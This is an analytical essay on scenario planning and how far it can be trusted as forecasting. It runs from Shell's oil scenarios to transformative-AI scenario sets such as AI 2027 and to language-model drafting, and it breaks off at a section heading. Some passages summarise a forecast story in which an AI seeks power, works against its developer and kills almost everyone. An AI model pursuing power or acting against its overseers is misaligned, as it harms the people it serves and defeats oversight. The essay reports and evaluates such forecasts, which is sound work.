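# Building Scenarios of Transformative AI with Experts and Language Models, and How Far They Can Be Trusted as Forecasts

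## What scenarios are for and what would make them reliable

A scenario describes a course of events leading from the present to a possible future. Armies, governments and companies write scenarios about matters that past data cannot settle, such as a war between nuclear powers or the arrival of a new technology. Scenario planning means preparing for different futures by writing usually three to five scenarios and testing decisions against each.

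A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen or a quantity will reach some level by a certain date, in terms specific enough to check later. An example is "Unemployment in Germany has a 30% chance of passing 8% before 2029." A scenario is a story about what might happen, such as one in which German firms replace their office staff with software, unemployment climbs and a new government taxes the software. The story alone doesn't give the probability of those events.

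Scenario writers start from drivers, the factors whose values distinguish one scenario from another. Common drivers in AI scenarios include the supply of computing power and the strictness of regulation. Writers also want each scenario to be internally consistent, meaning that its parts do not contradict or undermine one another, and plausible, meaning that it could happen given present knowledge. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that a plausible scenario need not be likely, and they treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

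Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often define it in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Language models such as Claude and GPT, which are AI systems trained on text to interpret and produce language, now help write about this future. They drafted most of the RAND report, and the human researchers then had to correct outdated facts and remove citations of nonexistent papers.

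### From nuclear war to oil

War games in the Prussian tradition opened with a "general situation", a note on the terrain, the weather and whatever else both sides would know. By 1966, according to the wargaming site opanalytics.ca, players had begun to call this a scenario. The strategist Herman Kahn, working at RAND in the 1950s, gave the word a broader meaning. The archival history *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) starts with a distinction that Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann made in 1957. Mathematics could handle "statistical uncertainty", which came from random fluctuation, but calculating probabilities would not remove "real uncertainty", which came from people's differing assumptions and aims, for instance over how to weigh civilian against military lives.

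Kahn offered scenarios as a way to think about this second kind. A scenario had to explain how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. He called the scenario a device for "stimulating and disciplining the imagination", and did not present it as a prediction. In 1961 he left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which was selling the method to companies by the end of the decade.

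One of its clients was the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, tried Kahn's approach on two uncertainties: how much natural gas would reach the market, and whether France would liberalise its oil trade. He considered two answers to each, which gave four scenarios. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. In 1971, Shell's central planners built another set of four scenarios. Each was internally consistent and together they covered a wide range of futures, but top managers found nothing in them to act on.

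Wack's team then looked for outcomes that were already settled because their causes had occurred. He compares this to seeing heavy rain fall on the upper Ganges, which lets an observer predict that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The planners studied the oil producers one by one and found that no country had both large reserves and the ability to spend the income from pumping them fast. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could use, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran had good reason to push up the price because its reserves would start to shrink within about five years. Meanwhile, oil imports into the United States, Europe and Japan were climbing.

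In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. The three A stories differed in whether markets responded, governments intervened, or no solution was found. In the B family, there was enough oil. One B story required ten years of low growth, and another required everybody to act with unusual foresight. The third, which the planners called "three miracles", required huge finds in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity.

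### What Shell foresaw

The embargo came in October 1973. Shell's planners had correctly expected producers to hold back oil for their own reasons, in a market too tight to absorb the loss. But they had the date wrong by about two years, and they did not foresee the trigger, a war between Egypt and Israel, because their stories were about producers' revenues. By 1973 they were certain of the disruption, but Wack writes that they did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how governments and companies would react.

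The scenarios had an uneven effect inside Shell. Wack thought he had won over a large share of the second rank of managers in 1972, but then discovered that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The embargo itself convinced the doubters. Wack's account is much more modest than the company's anniversary history, in which Shell (2013) wrote that the crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. His account is also more believable, because he admitted the limited effect despite having every reason to present the exercise favourably. He was still describing his own work twelve years after the event, so even the successes he listed deserve some caution.

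### Three uses that people confuse

People use scenarios to widen what they consider, to prepare decisions, and to predict. Shell did all three, often with the same stories.

The three-miracles scenario is an example of the first use. Nobody on the team believed it, but they used it to show managers who expected growth to continue how much would have to go right. According to Wack, this did more to win the managers' attention than the A family of scenarios did. The team had first wanted scenarios that it "would not be ashamed of" when it later compared them with reality, but after 1972 it wanted to change how managers saw the world.

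For the second use, Shell asked its operating companies to test their current strategies against two of the A stories, with the most benign B story as a check. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived five or fifteen years late. They thought both were illusory. Five years was about the time needed to bring a new plant into service, and fifteen the time to pay it off. The phantoms therefore let managers estimate how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that did not arrive, which is useful whether or not anybody knows the odds.

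The record on the third use, prediction, is less clear than later accounts suggest. In 1972 Wack called the A family the most likely outcome, and a year later his team discarded the B family and told managers that the disruption would happen. That was a confident prediction, though it had no date. Yet a 2013 retrospective in Harvard Business Review holds that Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting. Wack himself, quoted in the consultancy Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), named two other purposes, understanding risk and discovering new options.

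The confusion leads admirers to cite the embargo as proof that scenarios can foretell events, even though much of the benefit Wack describes came from stories he thought impossible. It also lets an author whose prediction fails say that the story was only meant to make people think.

### A set of stories or a single path

Wack argued against relying on one forecast because forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well until a good forecast would matter most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Contrasting scenarios guard against this kind of surprise by keeping several outcomes in view. Scenario writers normally attach no probabilities, so that readers do not focus on the most likely one and ignore the rest.

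Other authors write down the single course of events they think most likely, or close to it. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A single path contains dates and quantities, so readers can check it against what happens. But each event added to the path usually makes the whole less likely. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding the oil that the three-miracles story needed in any one region. If finds in different regions were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Events in a well-made story are seldom independent, since one leads to the next, but the whole can never be more probable than its least probable part. A best-guess path with fifty dated events will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, however well its authors understand the subject.

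### Calibration and the Brier score

Reliability means something different for each use of scenarios, but four tests cover most of what people mean by it: calibration, coverage, consistency and whether the scenarios improve decisions.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster says 80% on many occasions, the events should happen about 80% of the time. The usual way to score a single forecast is the Brier score:

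(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

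The score measures more than calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has an average score of 0.16. Someone who gave those eight events a 100% chance and the other two 0% would score 0.

Nobody can run this test for transformative AI yet, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration on short, well-defined questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by next year, may not carry over to long and vague ones. A published scenario or forecast can also affect the events it describes, which is called reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development. Shell's planners warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries about the coming disruption, and if those governments had cut consumption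 at once, the forecast might have proved false even though the warning was sound.

A set of scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored this way, because the formula needs a value for p. Giving every scenario equal weight would supply one, but the value would depend on how the planners divided the possibilities into scenarios. In Shell's 1972 set, three of six scenarios contained a supply disruption, so equal weights would imply a probability of 50% and a score of 0.25. If the planners had merged the three B scenarios into one, equal weights would imply 75% and a score of 0.06, even with no change in their view of the oil market.

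### Coverage, consistency and benefit

A scenario set has coverage if it included what happened. Coverage is the natural test for a scenario set because it needs no probabilities, but it is much easier to pass than it looks.

Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, starts from relations among six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) on 1 January 2021. It searches the chains of up to five events that its rules allow and returns one scenario for each combination of wars it can reach. It returned eight scenarios, and five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries fought in at least one of them. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had exchanged strikes: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario.

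Five pairs drawn at random from the fifteen would include all three wars about 2% of the time, but that is too easy a baseline to beat. At the starting date, the program's own data already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven. Five pairs drawn at random from the seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. The program was also built after the wars, and its creators present the comparison as an illustration, not a test.

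The coverage result also depends on how strictly one counts. All three wars overlapped in time, but the set contained only one of the overlaps, Iran fighting Israel and the United States together. Allowing seven events instead of five raises the number of outcomes from eight to eleven and adds the overlap between the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars. Fifteen pairs that are each at war or at peace allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. A set containing all of them would be certain to include what happened but would be useless to a planner. A coverage result therefore means little without the size of the set, the number of its outcomes that did not happen, and a comparison with a simple rival method.

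A large set of scenarios can still miss events that depend on something missing from the model. In a second case, on shipping routes, Polyscene could not produce Maersk's 2024 decision to move cargo across Panama by rail, because the model had no railway.

Anyone can check whether a scenario is consistent before events unfold. In a simplified retelling of the Shell case, Abdelwahed and colleagues rule out any scenario in which the oil cartel breaks up while its embargo stays in force, because a divided cartel could not enforce one. Such rules remove impossible scenarios but do not identify which of the rest is true. Shell's unhelpful 1971 scenarios, for example, were all consistent.

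The people who pay for scenarios care most about whether they lead to better decisions, which is also the hardest thing to test. Shell's history offers some evidence that they do. Wack credits the scenarios with pushing the company to decentralise, so that it adjusted faster after 1973, and in 1981 Shell sold its surplus oil before prices collapsed while rivals were stockpiling. Fosbrook, after studying the archives, considers a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's success questionable, and thinks that business publishers had an interest in selling the story. An article in the management magazine strategy+business reports that most companies find it hard to base decisions on the scenarios they write. Shell also differed from its rivals in other ways, including how decentralised it already was, so its results don't show how much the scenarios contributed. Measuring that would require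 comparable groups facing the same decision, some with scenarios and some without.

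## How experts build scenarios of transformative AI

Most groups that write AI scenarios work in one of two ways. Some combine the possible values of several drivers and write a story for each combination they want to keep. Others start from the present and write a single path, a few months or a year at a time, asking at each step what would follow from the story so far.

### The two-by-two grid

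The simplest way to combine drivers is the two-by-two grid, which Wack tried at Shell's French subsidiary. A group agrees on a question and a date, such as how AI will affect jobs by 2030. It lists the relevant drivers and ranks them by uncertainty and by impact, meaning how much each would change the answer. The ageing of the workforce, for example, has a large impact, but demographers can already predict most of it, so it belongs in every scenario. The two drivers that matter most and are hardest to predict become the axes, and the group writes a story for each of the four cells.

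The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes a set built on two such drivers, how far AI advances and how ready workers are for it. In outline, the cells call for stories like these:

| | Workers are ready | Workers are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances fast** | Firms reorganise around AI and most staff move into new roles | Firms automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment climbs |
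| **AI advances slowly** | Skilled staff use AI as an assistant and keep most of their work | Firms buy tools that few employees can use, and productivity hardly moves |

Four stories are quick to write and easy to remember, but the grid leaves out a lot. Suppose the group had listed five more yes-or-no drivers, such as whether China and the United States go to war and whether people can still control the most capable AI systems. Each cell would contain 2⁵, or 32, worlds, and its story would describe only one of them. For example, progress could be fast and workers well prepared while nobody can control the AI systems, but the grid puts that future in the same cell as one where people keep control.

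The two drivers are also related, although the layout suggests they are independent. Faster AI progress makes skills obsolete sooner, so workers are less likely to be ready when progress is fast, and the four cells are not equally likely. Each cell also describes only an end state. A country could go through mass unemployment in 2028 and have a well-prepared workforce by 2030, and a story written only about 2030 might leave out the two worst years.

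### From 512 combinations to ten stories

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis to build its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 because it wanted more than two axes. In this method, a group lists the possible values of every driver, forms all the combinations and removes the ones it does not want.

The staff began with 25 drivers, chosen because a change in any of them could alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. They cut the list to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan and a global recession as too far "upstream", since both would affect AI mainly through other drivers, and job losses as too far "downstream", since these depend largely on how well AI can work alone.

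Two of the remaining nine concerned capability: whether AI agents could reliably do routine office tasks, and whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Two concerned safety: whether safeguards could prevent large-scale misuse, and whether anyone had solved alignment (getting AI systems to share their developers' goals) for systems too capable for humans to check. Three concerned competition: whether America's lead over China was less than a year, whether one developer was at least a year ahead of all the others, and whether a very powerful model was available for anyone to download. The last two concerned politics: whether the United States and China were in a state-funded race, and whether at least 20 countries or regions had a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI.

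Each driver was either true or false, so there were 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The staff looked at pairs and triplets of drivers and described four kinds of future that they removed:

- An arms race without automated AI research, because they thought governments would not treat AI as a national security priority until it sped up its own development.
- Unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because less capable systems would pose less danger.
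- One developer a year ahead of everybody while America's lead over China was under a year, unless there was an international agreement.
- Powerful downloadable models that nobody misused on a large scale.

These four rules would leave 210 combinations, but some of the rules also remove possible futures. The Centre states that it left out harmless downloadable models because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because such a future was unlikely. The rule about the leading developer rests on the assumption that the leader would be American. Under the Centre's written definitions, a Chinese company a year ahead of the rest of the world would meet both conditions, so the rule removes that future too.

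The staff then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups by asking which differences would matter to a decision. They had no formula for this. Morphological analysis makes people look at combinations that a grid would hide and leaves a record of what they removed, but most of the narrowing still came from discussion in the office.

For *The future of AI*, staff at the Centre for Future Generations wrote ten year-by-year stories. Stories with the same early conditions shared an opening until some event separated them. A panel of 20 outside experts then commented on the drafts. The arms race story originally ended in war, but reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings. It also added a more decentralised ending to its fastest scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model. The final set has five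 scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a "take-off" in which AI rapidly improves itself. The staff say they chose the five for their plausibility and also to provoke thought.

The Centre chose its numbers after the stories were written. It assumed that the computing power behind the largest AI model would initially grow 2.5-fold a year in the plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in the take-off scenario, with growth slowing over time in both. Its graphs show the computing power assumed in each story, but they are not evidence that any of the stories will happen.

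### The British, OECD and RAND sets

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of British scenarios from 2023. For the original set, the Office worked with more than 70 experts and chose five drivers: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Combining two extremes for each driver gave 32 scenarios. The Office tested every outcome against every other and kept 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. People who vote for diversity tend to choose contrasting futures over ordinary ones, so the set shows the range of outcomes better than it shows which are likely.

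For the 2026 update, the Office made labour displacement a sixth driver and scored each driver from 1 to 5. This allows 15,625 combinations, but the new set has only five scenarios, most of which return to the themes of the old set. The exception is "Augmented Growth", in which AI brings an economic boom and people stay involved in most tasks. The Office added it to balance risks and opportunities. That is a sensible aim for a training tool, but it means the mix of hopeful and gloomy scenarios is not evidence of what the experts expect.

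The two organisations chose different drivers. Job losses have their own axis in the British set, whereas the Centre treated them as a consequence of other things. The Centre made an international agreement one of its nine drivers. The Office left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. It acknowledges that this is a limitation, because public trust could be one of the most important influences on the use of AI, especially if it led governments to intervene, which the scenarios don't cover. The Office also generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more widely, so none of its five scenarios explores a future in which law, cost or public hostility keeps very capable AI out of most workplaces.

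*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, describes a simpler set of four scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated progress. Arranging scenarios by the speed of progress suits officials who need a common baseline, but they have to work out for themselves how politics or misuse would change each one.

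RAND researchers have also asked whether one particular future is plausible enough to plan for. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) examined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They reviewed about 300 sources, first comparing existing forecasts and then looking for shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms that would make AGI implausible in the near future. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe should prepare. This approach is useful when officials doubt that a future is worth discussing. However, the core review covered only publications in English, which is a serious limitation for a study of competition with China.

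### Writing one path forward

In 2021 the research group AI Impacts held workshops at which participants wrote vignettes, or short stories, about how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" for one of these workshops. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way to 2026. He had meant to go on until AGI arrived but lost his nerve. Organisers of such workshops ask participants for their best guess and tell them not to write to entertain or to prove a point.

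Writing a scenario month by month makes the writer explain how one event leads to another. The writer has to decide, for example, what the Chinese government knows in June, what it can do about it and how Washington responds. A group filling in a grid can put an arms race in a cell without deciding who starts it.

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project, which used the same method to write *AI 2027*. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo.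 Thomas Larsen joined later that year, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its own AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI's help. China responds in mid-2026 by starting to merge its AI companies under state control, and in early 2027 it steals one of OpenBrain's models. One government is therefore already racing, whereas the Centre's rules allow an arms race only after AI has tripled the speed of research. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The company also finds signs that its AI is working against it, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In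 the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they switch to a safer design, which works.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can produce a story that is unlikely as a whole because it is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises, although he adds that any particular surprise would have given critics an easy target.

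The team aimed for the most likely outcome on the large questions, such as whether AI would turn against its makers, and accepted that most details would be wrong. For example, they had to give their AI specific goals, so they had it pursue things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and knowledge, as ends in themselves. Lifland recalls giving that particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

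The writers wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show how things might go well. They tried for some time to write a safer version, in which the world paused for longer than a few months, but could not find international politics that made it believable. Lifland thinks they learned something useful about how hard a long pause would be. They may also have failed because they were a small group that had already spent months on a story about a race.

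### How the models fed *AI 2027*

Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, timelines, take-off speed, AI goals and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the supplements turned the story from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". They influenced the plot much less than many readers assumed.

The writers put the figures for computing power almost directly into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several possibilities and used the one they thought most likely. The take-off model helped them space out the milestones. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then shortened the time according to how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take humans five years, for instance, would take six months if AI made research ten times faster. In the story, an AI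 that outperforms the best human coders appears in March 2027, one that outperforms the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence in December.

The 2027 date was Kokotajlo's median when the work began, meaning he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. He believed AI was already good at most short tasks and mainly needed more training on long ones. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the date because, as Lifland told AXRP, shifting the story by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or close to it, but its members' medians were later. The timelines supplement mostly explained their reasoning. The team estimated that it put about a twentieth as much work into the supplement as into the story, and almost none of the story's reviewers read the supplement.

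### Titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, based on a close reading of the code. One of the AI 2027 team's two methods extended a trend in AI's "time horizon", which the research organisation METR measures. A time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability means an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The team started from 15 minutes and asked when the horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace the best human coders.

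It gave a 45% weight to steady exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, and another 45% to faster growth. In the faster version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Lifland put the threshold at tasks that take a person ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. Reaching it from 15 minutes takes just over 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would take 52 doublings, but only 45 months, so the present abilities of AI hardly affect the date in this faster version. With steady doubling, the two starting points would give 73 and 234 months.

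Titotal also found that the team had not allowed for any uncertainty in the 10% figure, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Parts of the write-up, titotal found, also did not match the code. Many other curves fit METR's data and give very different dates.

Lifland and his colleagues answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They accepted that the model contained errors and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. They fixed the bugs, made the improvements the critics had suggested, and added a few small changes of their own. With Lifland's settings, these revisions moved the model's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of its arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

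The team kept the faster curve and now thinks it deserved more weight. The team argues that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If such an AI is possible, this is a good reason to expect growth to speed up at some point. But it does not show when or by how much, and the forecast date depends on both. Lifland told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the threshold. His co-author on the forecast, Nikola Jurkovic, had set the threshold at six weeks instead of ten years.

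Kokotajlo and his colleagues also defend publishing an imperfect model, arguing that people have to make decisions about AI anyway and that a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable as long as readers know how much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from intuition. The corrections to the model removed much of the numerical support that had made 2027 look like the result of a calculation, but they did not refute the story, because its date came from Kokotajlo's judgement.

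By August 2026 the team had added other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that extrapolating the trend in time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He expected AI to be able to replace a company's programmers when uplift reached 20. The part above 1 would then have grown from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

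The inputs still involve a lot of judgement. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4 in a survey. The authors found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the settings for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

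### From prediction to plan

In its next large scenario, the group describes what it wants to happen. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) sets out the idea behind it, which is that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The paper argues that many proposals sound good in the abstract but run into trouble once the writer has to decide who does what and when.

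The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, appeared in July 2026 after about a year's work. In it, the American and Chinese governments cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writers had America make only good choices and everyone else behave as they naturally would.

This is a useful way to find gaps in a plan, but how strictly it tests the plan depends on who writes the other actors' moves. One reader of the announcement objected that the story leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, even though politicians would have strong reasons to attempt one. The reader also thought the authors had tacitly assumed that by 2028 America's leaders would see AI much as safety researchers do. A plan's supporters are less likely to notice such assumptions because they share them.

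### Who gets invited

Every group described here relied on experts, and its choice of experts affected what it could imagine. The full version of the Forum's jobs study, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), draws mainly on chief strategy officers, the executives who plan for large companies. They know how firms make decisions about automation, but they see it from the employer's side. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people who worked in the AI industry to avoid commercial interests, but this also excluded the people who know most about unreleased models. The British government included people from industry.

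The same people also appear in several projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland sat on the Centre's panel, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Hobbs and Docherty, the first two authors of the OECD's scenarios, also advised the Centre. Daan Juijn, a lead author of the RAND Europe report, worked at the Centre and reviewed *AI 2027*. This overlap is reasonable because few people work full time on the subject. But when several of these organisations describe automated AI research starting a race between America and China, readers should not count each description as a separate opinion.

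Working in a group can also hide disagreement. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing an anonymous summary, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague. The Centre borrowed the repeated rounds of feedback, but its experts commented on shared drafts and talked in online meetings, where a junior researcher may hesitate to call a senior one's scenario absurd. The experts also received finished drafts, and it is easier to correct a scenario than to point out that a completely different one is missing.

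A single storyline also limits what the people testing it can examine. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group's tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of its story, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group chose that moment because it trusted the story up to that point more than the later events. Players can show that those later events might go differently, but they cannot test whether the world would reach the starting point.

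The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality competing scenario. Titotal responded with one called "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast.

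## Drafting scenarios with language models

A group can spend a year writing scenarios by hand, but a language model can draft a short one in seconds at almost no cost. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Spaniol and Rowland (2023), in *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, examined how such drafts could be used. They thought ChatGPT could supply raw material but would probably not replace the people who write scenarios, since the value of a draft depended on what the user could get the program to produce.

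Groups that write scenarios with a model divide the work in different ways. In some projects, the model writes whole stories and people throw out the bad ones. In others, people work out the story, and the model researches it and writes it up. A third approach is for people to choose the elements of a story and the model to combine them. How the work is divided affects which mistakes people can notice.

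### The model writes and people select

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4 to write stories about the harm that generative AI might do through the news media. They first asked for ten stories on each of ten broad themes, but the results were repetitive. For example, nine of the ten stories about well-being dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. They then gave the model a list of 50 specific impacts, such as clickbait and job loss, that researchers had drawn from scenarios written by people.

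For each impact, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029. It then rewrote each one as if Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which makes companies disclose certain uses of AI, had become law there. Two of the researchers read all 150 pairs and judged whether each story showed the intended impact. They dropped 11 of the 50 impacts because GPT-4 had produced at most one usable story out of three for each. It often went back to writing about fake news instead. Discrimination was among the missing impacts, and the researchers suspected that the model's content filter had blocked it. Anyone writing scenarios about the misuse of AI should check for similar gaps.

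The researchers then recruited 234 people in the United States to rate the remaining 117 pairs, with six people reading each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original stories averaged 3.94 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity. The rewritten versions scored 0.38 lower for severity and almost the same for plausibility. Severity fell clearly for stories about jobs and politics but did not change significantly for those about security or social cohesion.

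These ratings measure how readers reacted to the stories. They can't be used to judge whether the law would work, because GPT-4 made up the law's effects in each story. In one pair of stories, a woman named Mary keeps being shown partisan news. In the version with the law, she sees the label "AI-generated", becomes suspicious and looks for articles that argue the other side. Readers rated that version two points less severe, but a real person might ignore the label.

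GPT-4 was among the strongest models when Barnett and her colleagues collected their stories in February 2024, so its failure rate is now out of date. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes a newer project that divided the work in the same way. An OpenAI model wrote about 70 scenarios for each job on the risks of AI agents at work. Forty-five workers from ten occupations each rated ten scenarios about their own job, giving 450 ratings of about 100 scenarios. A Google model, rather than the OpenAI one, then rated the whole set, because models tend to rate their own writing too highly.

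The project also compared two models' scores, which rarely matched exactly on a five-point scale. For plausibility, though, the scores fell into the same broad band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time. If nearly all the scenarios are plausible, two models will agree this broadly almost every time, even if their scores don't help anyone choose the best five out of 70.

### People sketch and the model elaborates

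*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by the Oxford researchers Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes two companies that left more of the story to people. Both began with the "ghost scenario", the future that managers already assume when they make plans, and aimed to write scenarios that challenged it.

Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviewed its senior managers and listed 15 assumptions they shared, many of them about the supply of raw materials. In March 2024, 20 senior staff spent two days working on eight of these. The strategy team used language models to explore the results and to expand descriptions of 200 to 300 words into full scenarios. In one prompt, the team asked the model to make a description "more captivating", and in another they asked for a second opinion, including reasons why the future might not be plausible. Outside experts then reviewed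 the descriptions and the data behind them.

Within two months of starting, Fazer had about six scenarios, and it later dropped a few that were too similar or irrelevant. In one scenario, efforts to deal with climate change fall short and the crops Fazer depends on suffer badly. Until then, Fazer's managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

Unum, the British subsidiary of an American insurer, used models before and after its workshop. In January 2025 its strategy team drew a list of assumptions from a survey of executives and sorted them into 15 topics. The team asked a model for arguments for and against each assumption, with links to sources, and then read the sources itself. At a one-day workshop in February, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it destroys jobs, and arranged events into a path to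 2040. The strategy team merged similar paths and checked that each differed enough from the ghost scenario. A model then wrote up the ghost scenario and three alternatives as stories about life in Britain in 2040. The team also used AI to make a three-minute video of each.

Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time Fazer needed to produce its stories and videos and cut Unum's by 40%. The estimates leave out the interviews and workshops, and they rest on a guess about how long the same work would have taken by hand. They also include time saved on videos that, according to the article, the companies would not have made without AI. Two of the article's four authors work for the companies. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that a pilot project cut staff hours by 60–70% and produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. Neither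 source compared the quality of the scenarios with that of scenarios written by hand.

### Participants choose the ingredients

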